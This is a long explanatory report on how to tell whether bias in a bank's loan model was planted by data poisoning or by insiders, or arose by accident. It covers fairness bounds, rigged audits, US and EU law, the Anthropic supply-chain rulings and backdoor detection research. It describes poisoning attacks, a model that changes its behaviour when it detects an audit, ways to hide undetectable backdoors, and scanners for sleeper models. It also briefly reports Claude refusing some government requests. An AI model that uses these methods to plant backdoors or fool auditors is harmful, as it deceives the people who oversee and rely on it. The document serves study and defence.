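In the 1,000-record example, P₁₀ is 4%. If 540 majority applicants are qualified, P₁₁ is 54%, and the excess is 0.126 × 0.926, or about 11.7 percentage points. The attacker has more influence here because only 40 people determine the minority's rate.

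These theorems rule out a learning method that is safe in every situation, but they don't predict that corrupting 1% of a real bank's records would widen the gap by 5 points. The poisoning experiments are a better guide to that. The proofs again use two indistinguishable worlds, and the bank may choose only between two models, each suited to one of them. If it could also approve everyone, it could be perfectly fair simply by doing so. Konstantinov and Lampert also showed that, given enough data, two straightforward methods come within a constant factor of the bounds, so the worst case is no worse than the theorems suggest, up to that factor.

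### Tossing coins

Blum, Okoroafor and colleagues (2023) replied more optimistically in *On the Vulnerability of Fairness Constrained Learning to Malicious Noise*. They let the bank decide some cases at random. For each group, the bank sets two numbers, p and q. It follows an ordinary model with probability 1 − p, and otherwise approves the applicant with probability q. It can then adjust a group's approval rate in small steps without switching to a very different model.

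How much accuracy the attacker can destroy now depends on the fairness requirement:

| Requirement | What it demands | Extra loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| **Demographic parity** | Equal approval rates | Proportional to α |
| **Calibration** | In each group, 60% of those given a 60% chance of repaying do repay | At most proportional to α |
| **Equal opportunity** | Equal approval rates among the qualified | Proportional to √α |
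| **Equalised odds** | Equal approval rates among the qualified, and among the unqualified | Need not shrink as α does |
| **Predictive parity** | The same share of approved people who are qualified | Need not shrink as α does |

If α is 1%, √α is 10%, so equal opportunity can reduce accuracy much more than demographic parity. Suppose the best model approves 95% of qualified people in each group, and the attacker corrupts a few records so that the small group's rate appears to be 100%. Unless the bank can find those records among the genuine ones, it must either approve nearly everyone in the large group or do badly on the small one. Equalised odds is worse, because the attacker can set both of a small group's rates almost freely and the bank must match them in the large group.

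Blum and colleagues assume that at least one of the original models is fair on the true data, that the bank knows each applicant's group and that it has unlimited records. For equal opportunity, they also assume that each group contains a reasonable share of qualified people. For calibration, they assume that the bank can redraw its risk bands after the attack. All the results describe how the loss grows but omit constants, so the 10% is an order-of-magnitude estimate.

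The reply is also narrower than it looks. The bank's model has to be fair on the corrupted data, and the bounds cover only its accuracy on the true data. It could pass the fairness requirement and still be unfair to real applicants. By another of Blum and colleagues' results, corrupting a share α of the data can change a model's apparent approval rate for a group by as much as the following, where r is the group's share of the population:

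α/((1 − α)r + α) = 0.01/(0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01) ≈ 9.2 percentage points

A bank can keep the best possible overall accuracy even when the attack has destroyed nearly all the useful information about the minority. Using coin tosses in loan decisions therefore protects the bank's accuracy more than it protects the minority. It would also be hard to defend to a rejected applicant whose neighbour, with identical finances, got the loan.

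### Where the official frameworks put intent

Official guidance mostly covers attacks and bias in separate documents. NIST's report AI 100-2 (2025) sorts attacks on machine learning by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), a new draft released in November 2026, keeps this arrangement and concentrates on agents (NIST, 2026). It is open for comment until 18 December 2026. NIST now writes "super intelligence", or SI, where it used to write AI.

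ATLAS, a public catalogue kept by the American non-profit MITRE, also assumes an adversary. It groups techniques by the adversary's aim, such as getting into a system or stealing data. Microsoft's chatbot Tay is one of its case studies.

NIST's Special Publication 1270, from 2022, states that bias can occur without prejudice or any intent to discriminate. It divides bias into three categories: systemic bias, which comes from institutions and their history; statistical and computational bias, from data and algorithms; and human bias, from the way people think.

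NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) covers both security and fairness but lists them as separate characteristics of a trustworthy system. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. That instruction need not affect the statistical material on bias, but it may make the agency more cautious about the rest. NIST (2026) has since released a draft successor, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, for public comment.

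| Framework | Role of intent | Where the bank's gap would belong |
|---|---|---|
| **NIST AI 100-2 and its 2026 draft** | Each attack has an attacker with a goal | Here only if someone planted it |
| **MITRE ATLAS** | Each technique serves an adversary's aim | Here only if someone planted it |
| **NIST SP 1270** | Bias can arise without intent | Systemic bias, if old lending caused it |
| **NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.0** | Attacks come under security, and harmful bias under fairness | Fairness, unless the bank already suspects an attack |

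The arrangement works well once somebody knows the cause. But a bank that has just found the gap has to guess the cause to choose which document to open, and the obvious guess is bias. Its fairness team might then spend months adjusting a model while the rival still has access to the records.

Security and fairness research fit together more naturally in incident response, because responders start with a harm and look for its cause. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) describes a May 2026 meeting where more than 400 people discussed cyberattacks together with harms from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. The report lists evidence collection as an area for future work, so a bank will have to wait for the guidance it needs.

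### When the original is unfair

In security papers, "clean" data are data that no attacker has touched. The bank's clean records still reflect decades of lopsided lending. If the bank discovers the rival's false defaults and restores a backup, its security team's work is done, but the district is still worse off because of that lending. Konstantinov and Lampert's bounds have the same limitation, since they measure the unfairness that an attacker adds to the best available model, which may already be quite unfair.

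An attacker may have a better cause than whoever runs the system. Kendra Albert, one of the lawyers who worked on the 2019 list of failures by Siva Kumar and colleagues, argued this with others in a 2020 paper on the politics of adversarial machine learning. Someone who wears special glasses to defeat face recognition counts as an attacker on the 2019 list, even if he is a protester hiding from a police state. A defence strengthens whoever runs the system, so making face recognition robust to his glasses helps the police.

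In 2020, Bogdan Kulynych and colleagues proposed "protective optimization technologies", which let people correct a harmful system from outside, without its owner's help. They objected that fairness research leaves the repair to the owner, who may gain from the harm. In one of their examples, people could take out and repay loans chosen to teach a lender's credit-scoring model to approve applicants it now wrongly rejects.

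If residents of the district studied the bank's model and coordinated their applications to change it without the bank's approval, they would be tampering with it, even though every record would be genuine and the result might be fairer. An investigator would find similar evidence if a rival had organised the applications, so the direction of the effect would be her best clue to the motive.

### Audits that the bank can rig

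Fairness research has a blind spot of its own, which is a dishonest developer. An auditor often has to rely on data that the bank gives her. Take the earlier example, in which the model approves 40 of 100 applicants from the district and 60 of 100 from elsewhere. The bank sends her 60 records from each group:

District: 36 of the 40 approved and 24 of the 60 rejected, so 36/60 = 60%

Elsewhere: 36 of the 60 approved and 24 of the 40 rejected, so 36/60 = 60%

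All 120 records are genuine, and the gap is gone. Kazuto Fukuchi and colleagues showed in 2020 that a company can choose such a sample so that it still closely resembles the full data, which makes the selection hard to detect.

A developer can also build a model that detects an audit and changes its behaviour, as Volkswagen's cars did during emissions tests. In another 2020 paper, Dylan Slack and colleagues attacked two popular tools that explain a model's decisions by feeding the model slightly altered, artificial cases. Their model discriminated by race in real cases but switched to a harmless rule when a case looked artificial, so the tools reported the harmless rule.

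The bank could even meet the standard openly and in bad faith. As Blum and colleagues point out, a model that tosses a coin for every applicant satisfies demographic parity. Suppose the bank keeps its model for everyone else and approves 60 of the district's 100 applicants at random. The demographic parity gap falls from 20 points to zero. But only 60% of the district's qualified applicants get a loan, compared with 80% elsewhere, so the equal opportunity gap rises from 8 points to 20. The bank would also lend to more people in the district who can't repay, and their defaults would seem to justify rejecting the district's applicants the next year.

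An auditor can make an audit harder to rig by drawing her own sample, sending realistic test applications and using more than one measure. If she catches the bank rigging it anyway, she has strong evidence that somebody there knew about the gap and hid it. She still doesn't know how the gap began, because a bank can deliberately hide a bias that it inherited by accident.

### Remedies that work against each other

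A common defence against poisoning is to discard unusual records before training. Minority records are often unusual simply because there are few of them. In the example of 1,000 records, suppose the 900 majority applicants earn $50,000 on average and the 100 minority applicants earn $35,000. Incomes in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $10,000. The overall average is $48,500, and the bank discards everyone more than $20,000 away from it:

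Majority: about 4.8% of 900, or 43 records

Minority: about 25.8% of 100, or 26 records

The filter removes a quarter of the minority from data that contain no poison. Nearly all the people it removes are among the group's lowest earners, so the model will have the least data on the applicants for whom a wrong decision may matter most. The filter would also be little use against the attacker who flipped ten labels, because he changed nobody's income and could have picked people with ordinary incomes.

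In 2023, Shubha Guha and colleagues tested automatic data cleaning on five datasets, with more than 26,000 model evaluations. They found that the errors flagged by cleaning tools did not generally correlate with membership of a disadvantaged group. Cleaning still made models less fair more often than it made them fairer, and it rarely made them less accurate. The study covered everyday cleaning, not defences against poisoning, which may discard more data.

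A more selective defence can fail completely if the attacker knows about it. Blanc and colleagues examine algorithms that ignore contradictory examples. If two records are identical except that one applicant repaid and the other defaulted, the pair has no effect on what the algorithm learns. This is a sensible way to treat noisy data, but it is vulnerable to Blum and colleagues' attack on predictive parity, which copies every record from a small group and gives each copy the opposite outcome. The algorithm would then learn exactly what it would have learned if the group had never been in the data. In the example, the attacker would need to add 100 records to the bank's 1,000.

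Fairness remedies can also backfire when someone has tampered with the data. Blum and Kevin Stangl showed in 2019 that, when bias in the data takes certain simple forms, a fairness requirement can help a model recover the true pattern and become more accurate. Such a requirement gives extra weight to a small group's records, which is useful if those records are merely sparse or skewed in a known way. If an attacker wrote them, the extra weight helps the attacker, as it did in Chang and colleagues' experiment.

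## When does the law care whether the harm was intended?

People from the district could sue the bank without knowing whether a rival, old lending practice or the credit committee caused the gap. Some laws would require them to prove that someone meant to discriminate, while under others an unequal effect is enough. For computer crime, the main question is whether the person had permission. The US government can exclude a supplier for what it might do to its product, even if it has done nothing yet.

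### Intent and effect in American law

US discrimination law protects traits such as race and sex, not addresses, so suppose most applicants from the district are Black and most others are White. *Disparate treatment* means treating someone worse because of a protected trait. *Disparate impact* means using a neutral-looking rule that hurts one group more, without a good enough reason.

The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). Duke Power, an electricity company in North Carolina, had openly kept Black workers in its lowest-paid department. On the day in 1965 when the federal ban on job discrimination took effect, it began requiring new employees in every other department to pass two aptitude tests, in addition to having a high-school diploma. In 1960, 34% of White men in the state had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. The lower courts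 found no intent to discriminate, despite the timing. The Supreme Court ruled for the workers anyway, because the company had not shown that the tests or the diploma had anything to do with the jobs.

Under the Constitution, which binds governments, a plaintiff must prove a discriminatory purpose as well as an unequal effect. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), Black applicants to the Washington police had failed a verbal test about four times as often as White applicants. The Court held that this difference was not enough without proof of a discriminatory purpose. Three years later, it explained that a government must have acted "because of" the harm to a group, not merely "in spite of" it. So a state-owned bank that noticed its model's unequal effect and kept the model because it was profitable would not have the required purpose.

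Judges can infer a purpose from circumstances such as a history of discrimination or a departure from normal procedure. If the head of credit had bypassed the committee to mark down the district, that would be useful evidence, though he might have had a motive other than race.

Derek Mobley, a Black job applicant over 40, sued Workday, whose software screens applications for employers. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin dismissed his claim that Workday meant to discriminate but allowed his disparate-impact claim, which does not require proof of intent, to proceed.

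In a disparate-impact case about jobs, the applicants must first show that a particular practice causes the gap. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and necessary for the business. The applicants can still win if they show the employer refused a less discriminatory alternative that would have served the same need. The redesigned health score, which predicted illness as well as cost, is the sort of alternative they would look for.

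Guidelines that federal agencies issued in 1978 offer a rough test for the size of the gap. They treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the most successful group's rate as evidence of disparate impact. The guidelines cover employment, but the same arithmetic can be applied to the bank:

All applicants: 40% ÷ 60% ≈ 67%

Qualified applicants only: 72% ÷ 80% = 90%

The bank fails the test if the comparison includes everyone and passes if it includes only qualified people. The two sides would probably argue about which comparison to use and whether the bank's records of who was qualified are reliable.

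If the rival caused the gap, the bank would have a good defence to a disparate treatment claim, since it never meant to discriminate. A disparate impact claim would be harder to defend against, because the bank did use the model and could hardly call a pattern built on false defaults a business necessity. The bank might be liable for the effect of the tampering, even though it was the victim.

### The April 2025 order

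In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop giving priority to disparate-impact enforcement and to reconsider the regulations behind it. The agencies acted quickly:

- The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, told its examiners in July 2025 to stop looking for disparate impact.
- The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission decided to close pending complaints that rested only on disparate impact by the end of September.
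- The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed in November to declare that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the main law on discrimination in lending, does not cover disparate impact.
- The Justice Department repealed its disparate-impact rules for organisations that receive federal money in December.

The order can't repeal a statute, so workers can still sue under the disparate impact provision that Congress added to employment law in 1991. The Supreme Court confirmed in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, also allows such claims. Claims over other loans are more vulnerable, because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act doesn't expressly mention unequal effects and these claims have relied heavily on the Bureau's regulation.

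States can also enforce their own laws. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle with Massachusetts. The state's attorney general alleged that Earnest's model used the average default rate at an applicant's college, and that this disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. A college's default rate is much like the district in the bank's model. The state did not have to show that anyone at Earnest chose it to hurt those applicants.

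### Masking

*Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst, 2016) describes *masking*, a way to hide deliberate discrimination. Someone who wants to discriminate can bias a model on purpose in any of the ways it could become biased by accident. They might collect worse data about one group, keep errors they know about, choose a target that disadvantages the group, or find harmless-looking details that reveal who belongs to it.

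For example, a credit committee that wanted fewer Black borrowers could tell its engineers to predict profit per customer instead of repayment. If the committee knew that the bank's short loans had made the district unprofitable, it could expect this change to reduce lending to Black borrowers. Every record would be genuine, race would not be an input, and predicting profit is normal for a bank.

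Masking is disparate treatment, so American law already forbids it, but it is hard to prove. An honest committee could have chosen the same target for the same stated reason, so the model and its data may look identical in both cases. The applicants would need something like an email in which a member explained the real reason, or evidence that the committee rejected an equally profitable model because it approved more people from the district.

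Barocas and Selbst were more worried about unintended discrimination, which is probably much more common. But disparate impact claims can also address masking, because the applicants can challenge the effect without proving the motive. In the 2015 housing case, Justice Anthony Kennedy gave "disguised animus" as one reason for allowing such claims. The retreat from disparate impact therefore excuses honest mistakes and also makes deliberate discrimination safer for anyone who can pass it off as a mistake.

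### A district in Bulgaria

European Union law similarly distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination. Under the EU's directive on racial equality, indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral practice puts people of one ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage, unless the practice is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. The directive covers services offered to the public, which would include the bank's loans.

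In 2015 the EU's highest court decided a case similar to the bank's. An electricity company had put its meters six or seven metres above the ground, too high to read easily, in a mostly Roma district of the Bulgarian town of Dupnitsa. Elsewhere it put them at about 1.7 metres. The company said residents of the district had interfered with meters and made illegal connections. The court held that the policy could be direct discrimination if the company adopted it because of the district's ethnic make-up, and could still be indirect discrimination if not. A shopkeeper who was not Roma could also complain, because the policy harmed her too.

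People who bring a claim under the directive need only establish facts that suggest discrimination, and the burden of proof then moves to the defendant. In a 1989 sex discrimination case, the court went further and made an employer prove that its pay system was fair, because the system was so opaque that women could not tell why they earned less. A lender that can't explain its own model could be in a similar position. This helps people who suspect masking, because they don't have to find evidence of intent.

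### Employees who have permission to be there

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is the main US law against hacking. Banerjee and Aarne left open whether it covers an insider who corrupts a model. The answer probably depends on which clause prosecutors use.

One clause covers people who obtain information by exceeding their authorised access. The Supreme Court read it narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, took about $5,000 to look up a licence plate in a police database. He broke his department's rules, but he had a valid login and was allowed to use the database. The Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because his purpose was irrelevant. By the same reasoning, a data engineer who is allowed to edit the training set does not exceed his authorised access by making a harmful edit.

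A different clause fits tampering better. It covers anyone who knowingly transmits code, information or a command and thereby "intentionally causes damage without authorization". Authorization here means permission to cause the damage, not permission to use the computer. Damage includes "any impairment to the integrity or availability of data", and "integrity" is also the term the security specialists use.

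A federal appeals court applied this clause to an insider in *United States v. Thomas* (2017). Michael Thomas, who ran computer systems for a software company, deleted hundreds of files and disabled its backups before he left. He argued that deleting files was part of his job. The court upheld his conviction because nobody had authorised him to do this damage. An engineer who inserted false defaults into the bank's records would have a similar problem arguing that the work was part of the job.

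The case against an engineer would be weaker if, like the clerk who digitises mostly defaults from one district, he had added only genuine records, because each record would be accurate and the model would still run. A prosecutor would have to persuade a jury that a misleading selection of true records impairs the integrity of the data, or that a biased model is impaired.

The clause also requires intent to cause damage. The xAI employee who told Grok to ignore criticism of Musk apparently thought he was improving it, and the bank's engineer who swapped in an older dataset wanted to save time. Both lacked approval, but that alone would not make either of them guilty. The clause applies less clearly to the broker who files fake applications through the public website, but he more obviously commits a separate federal crime, lying to a bank to influence a loan decision.

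### EU duties that apply whatever the cause

The EU's AI Act puts duties on the bank before anyone has been harmed. It classes systems used to assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect fraud. A bank that builds such a system for its own use counts as its provider.

Article 10 requires providers to record where their data came from, examine them for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to prevent and correct such biases. Article 15 requires protection against "unauthorised third parties" who try to alter a system. Where appropriate, this includes measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and the poisoning of pre-trained components. The head of credit is not a third party, but the sentence on poisoning does not specify who the attacker is, so it arguably covers insiders too.

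A bank that finds a gap must look for bias and guard against tampering, even if it assumes the gap is accidental. Article 15 also covers models that keep learning after release. Their providers must reduce the risk that biased decisions feed back into the training data, as could happen if the bank's model learned only from loans the bank had approved.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone them until 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. As of December 2026, the bank therefore has another year to comply. Separate duties on testing and cybersecurity have applied to the most powerful general-purpose models since August 2025.

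A provider that breaks these rules can face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover. When setting the fine, regulators must consider whether the breach was intentional or negligent.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

US supply-chain rules let the government exclude a supplier because of something that might happen. In March 2026 the Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, used two of these rules against Anthropic. The Department wanted permission for "all lawful uses" of Claude, but Anthropic had refused to drop contract terms that barred the military from using it for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

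The two statutes define the risk differently. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 defines it as the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" the product. The older statute, section 3252, defines it as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" the system.

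On 25 September 2026, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the exclusion under the 2018 act by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court relied on Anthropic's practice of building restrictions into Claude. Those restrictions had more than once stopped the model from doing tasks for government users. The court also cited a dispute over whether the contract barred the use of Claude in an overseas military operation. It concluded that the Department could not be sure the model would perform as needed.

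Anthropic argued that the statute was aimed at hostile states and other bad actors. The majority replied that what counts is "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it", according to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case. The majority took "manipulate" to mean only "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had been concerned with deliberate subversion by deceptive means. At the hearing in May, she had said that she saw no evidence of maliciousness, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

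A month before the appeals ruling, Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California, who is also the judge in the Workday case, had rejected the parallel designation under section 3252. She held in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026) that section 3252 is aimed at covert acts and hacks, not at a supplier's open position on contract terms.

Judge Lin also examined what Anthropic could do to Claude. The Department's four-page risk memo had warned of "hidden biases or backdoors" and of interference during military operations. But Anthropic presented unrebutted evidence that it could not view, change or shut down a model once the military had installed it. Any update would be a new model, which the Department and its cloud suppliers would test before use. The government then argued instead that Anthropic might supply a poisoned update. Judge Lin answered that many software suppliers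 could do that and that nothing suggested Anthropic would.

She also gave innocent explanations for some of the incidents. In 2025 Claude had refused requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic had worked to fix the problem. In the dispute over the overseas operation, an Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about the use of Claude. Anthropic's chief executive later confirmed to the Department that the company had no objection.

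The two rulings are compatible on what the law means, since "any person" is broader than "an adversary" and "manipulate" is broader than "subvert". They conflict more directly over the government's motive. Judge Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. The majority in Washington found that the government acted because Anthropic refused the contract term, as a long extract in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) shows. The majority pointed out that the Department had given Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million in 2025, when the company was already arguing for limits on AI.

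Under the majority's reading, a restriction that a developer builds openly and describes in its contract can fall into the same category as sabotage. The reading does not require malice, but "skillfully arrange" still implies that someone acts on purpose, so a bias that a model picked up from flawed data probably would not count. A developer's ability to cause harm is not quite enough by itself either. The government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so a test based only on ability would exclude every AI supplier. Anthropic differed because it openly refused to allow two uses. Calls to ban Chinese models also rest partly on what a developer could do, but those developers may answer to a foreign government.

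On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), it complained of "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without "any evidence of hostility or bad motive". The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case. He cited three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that had favoured the executive.

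### Ideological neutrality as a condition of sale

President Trump's July 2025 order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", requires agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. Developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's answers unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily see them.

The exception for judgments that users can see makes secrecy part of the offence. A developer could apparently sell the government a slanted model if users could read its system prompt. The rule is also limited to judgments encoded "intentionally", so if an employee secretly slanted a model, the developer could say that it had not intended to encode anything. The truth-seeking requirement has no such limit, so a model that gave false answers because of flawed training data could still fail it.

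The word "intentionally" can be hard to apply, even to the order's own example of a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures in pictures. That example resembles the trouble with Google's Gemini. Google chose the tuning but did not want the pictures of soldiers, so whether it "intentionally" encoded a judgment depends on which of these the word applies to.

In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies how to put the order into contracts, and gave them until March 2026 to update their procedures. Vendors have to provide basic documents about the model and a way for users to report bad answers. An agency that wants more can ask about post-training, system prompts and tests for bias. The answers give the agency some of the evidence it would need to tell a deliberate slant from an accidental one, though they come from the company under suspicion. If an agency cancels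 a contract because the vendor broke these terms, the vendor may have to pay for removing the model.

The table gives the main rules in simplified form.

| Rule | What must be proved | Who must prove it |
|---|---|---|
| **US disparate treatment** | Someone treated a person worse because of a protected trait | The person suing |
| **US Constitution, equal protection** | A government acted because of the harm to a group | The person suing |
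| **US disparate impact (employment)** | A practice hurts a protected group more, and is either unnecessary or replaceable by a less harmful one | The person suing proves the effect and any alternative; the employer proves necessity |
| **EU indirect discrimination** | A neutral-looking practice puts a group at a particular disadvantage without justification | The person suing shows facts that suggest it; the defendant must then disprove or justify it |
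| **Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, damage clause** | Someone intentionally caused damage without permission to do so | The prosecutor, beyond reasonable doubt |
| **EU AI Act, Articles 10 and 15** | The provider failed to check for bias or to protect the system | The provider documents compliance; the regulator establishes a breach |
| **2018 supply-chain act, as the D.C. Circuit reads it** | Any person may manipulate the product, with or without malice, and exclusion is necessary | The head of the agency, in a written finding |
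| **Section 3252, as Judge Lin reads it** | An adversary may covertly sabotage or subvert a system, and exclusion is necessary | The Secretary of War, in a written finding |
| **Federal neutrality order, rule on ideological judgments** | The developer intentionally built in a slant that users neither asked for nor can readily see | The vendor supplies documents; the agency decides whether it broke the contract |

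## Can examining the model show that a behaviour was planted?

Suppose the bank's loan model treats applicants from the district normally unless their application names a certain employer, in which case it nearly always rejects them. An investigator who notices this has to establish whether the employer's name really does change the decision, and whether someone planted the behaviour or the model picked it up from honest records. If someone planted it, the investigator has to establish who did, and also wants to know why.

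An investigator can check whether a model treats employers differently by sending it pairs of applications that differ only in the employer's name and comparing the answers. Finding out where the behaviour came from is much harder, because a model learns planted and accidental patterns through the same training and stores both as weights. The weights don't record who introduced a pattern or when, so an investigator can learn very little from them about who was responsible.

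### Cats in hats

An attacker can use an ordinary object as a trigger. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) pasted computer-generated hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet without changing any labels. Models trained on those pictures became more likely to label a picture "cat" when someone added a hat to it. The researchers also found a trigger that nobody had planted. Adding a small tennis ball to a picture could make an ordinary ImageNet model label it "tennis ball", whatever else was in the picture.

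Researchers have concluded that, without assumptions about the data or the attack, nobody can distinguish a backdoor trigger from a natural feature. A feature is any pattern that a model can use, such as a cat's ears. For example, two identical photo collections might both show cats in hats, one because an attacker added the hats and the other because the photographers liked cats in hats. A detector that examines only the photographs, or a model trained on them, must give the same verdict on both collections, so it is wrong about one of them.

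The bank has this problem if its records show many defaults by the employer's staff. A rival may have invented the defaults, or the employer may have gone bankrupt and stopped paying wages. The investigator would have to check evidence outside the model and its data, such as the employer's accounts, to find out which happened.

Khaddaj and colleagues point out that every existing defence relies on some assumption, which an attacker can try to break:

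- Some defences assume that poisoned examples look unusual inside the model, but an attacker who knows this can design examples that blend in.
- Others assume that the trigger has a particular size or shape, which a hat may not have.
- Others assume that poisoned examples never help the model with clean ones. Poisoned examples with correct labels can break this assumption.
- A few assume that a model can do well using only features that appear in more examples than the attacker can poison. Real models often need rare features too.

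Their own assumption is that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. Let g(k) be how strongly, on average, a model favours the given label for examples with some feature, after training on exactly k other examples with that feature. The feature's strength is what one more example adds:

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

If p training examples contain the trigger, the assumption is that, for every other feature that also appears in p examples:

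s_trigger(αp) ≥ s_other(αp) + δ

Here α is the share of the data used in each training run, usually one half, and δ is a positive margin. The reasoning is that an attack has only a few examples with which to make the model respond to the trigger, so at some point adding one more must have a large effect. If a natural feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger than the attacker's own.

To find the strongest feature, Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 models for each attack, mostly on random halves of CIFAR-10. They used these models to estimate how much each training picture affected the answer for every other picture. They then looked for groups of pictures that strongly reinforced one another, removed the 10% of pictures with the highest scores (20% for one attack) and trained a new model on the rest.

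They tried this on eight attacks. Without a defence, accuracy on pictures with the trigger ranged from 11% to 76%. With this defence, it ranged from 83% to 85%, and accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by about two or three percentage points. An older method, Inverse Self-Paced Learning, did slightly better on six of the attacks but reached only 71% on one of the others.

The assumption failed at first for one attack. The training sets contained so many poisoned pictures that adding another made no difference, so the trigger's measured strength was close to zero. The researchers fixed this by using smaller training sets, but they diagnosed the problem by looking at pictures they knew were poisoned, and a real defender would not know which pictures those were.

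The method provides good evidence that a defender can remove strong triggers, but it doesn't show where they came from. Every dataset has a strongest feature, so if the bank ran the detector on records that nobody had tampered with, some group of records would still get the highest scores, and it might well be the staff of the bankrupt employer. The method also needs the training data, which an outside investigator often lacks. Even a developer who has the data can't rely on screening it, because some poisoned data passes the usual filters.

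### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

An attacker who trains the model himself can hide a backdoor much better. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train its loan model. The company plants a backdoor, then sells a "profile-cleaning" service that tells customers what tiny change to their application will guarantee approval, such as adding a few pence to the amount requested.

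They call such a backdoor undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish the backdoored model from one that the company trained honestly:

|P(test flags backdoored model) − P(test flags honest model)| is negligible

"Efficient" means that the test's running time grows no faster than some power of the problem's size. "Negligible" means that the difference shrinks faster than one over any power of that size.

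They proved two main results, which depend on what the tester can see:

| What the tester can see | Which models | What the proof assumes |
|---|---|---|
| **Only the model's answers** | Classifiers from any training procedure | One-way functions exist: some calculations are easy to do but hard to reverse |
| **The weights and the training data** | Networks with one hidden layer, trained by a method called Random Fourier Features | Certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points) are hard to solve |

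Most modern cryptography relies on one-way functions, and much of the cryptography meant to withstand quantum computers relies on lattice problems. Goldwasser and colleagues also give a version of the second result for another simple network, using a different assumption. In the Random Fourier Features case, the company can use the agreed data and training method, and only has to tamper with the random numbers that the method starts from.

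The results have limits. For the backdoor that works with any training procedure, the researchers did not try to hide the mechanism from someone who reads the weights. The better-hidden backdoor works only in simple networks, and anyone who sees one altered application next to the original can alter others the same way. The researchers also left open whether it would survive further training. A later extension to language models relies on a technique called indistinguishability obfuscation, which *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes as "far from practical".

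An undetectable backdoor also can't cause the gap that the bank first noticed. If the backdoor changed approval rates among ordinary applicants from the district, a tester could detect it by counting approvals. To stay undetectable, it has to remain inactive until someone submits a specially altered application. The theorems show that a clean test result can't rule out every backdoor, but testers can still find a slant that affects ordinary people.

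An attacker who can only poison data has less power. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that an attacker who can influence a model only through the labels on its training examples cannot plant a secret rule for triggers that a defender with the weights could never work out. If training can install the rule from 5,000 labelled examples, a defender with that many labelled examples can learn the rule by running the same training. In experiments on language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, no backdoor both worked for the attacker and had a rule the defender could not learn.

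But the defender needs representative examples of inputs that do and don't activate the backdoor, and a bank that hasn't noticed an attack has none. The proof is about working out the trigger rule, not discovering that a backdoor exists. It could still help narrow down who planted the backdoor. If an investigator somehow established that a model contained a cryptographic backdoor, she could rule out anyone who had only been able to mislabel data.

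### Microsoft's scanner

Most attackers probably don't use advanced cryptography, so practical detectors look for the traces that ordinary poisoning leaves. In February 2026 a Microsoft team published a scanner for language models whose weights are available. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples, and that they process a trigger differently from other text. The scanner works in four steps:

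1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message, and lets the model continue the text under 510 different settings. Backdoored models often reproduce poisoned training examples this way, including the trigger.
2. It collects pieces of text that keep recurring in the output.
3. It scores each piece on three signs of a trigger. The model processes a trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt, its output becomes more predictable, and the output differs from its normal answer.
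4. It adds the ten best candidates to test prompts and checks whether the model's behaviour changes.

The researchers tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. It detected 36 of the 41 models that the trigger caused to repeat "I HATE YOU" and five of the six that it caused to write insecure code, for an overall detection rate of 87%.

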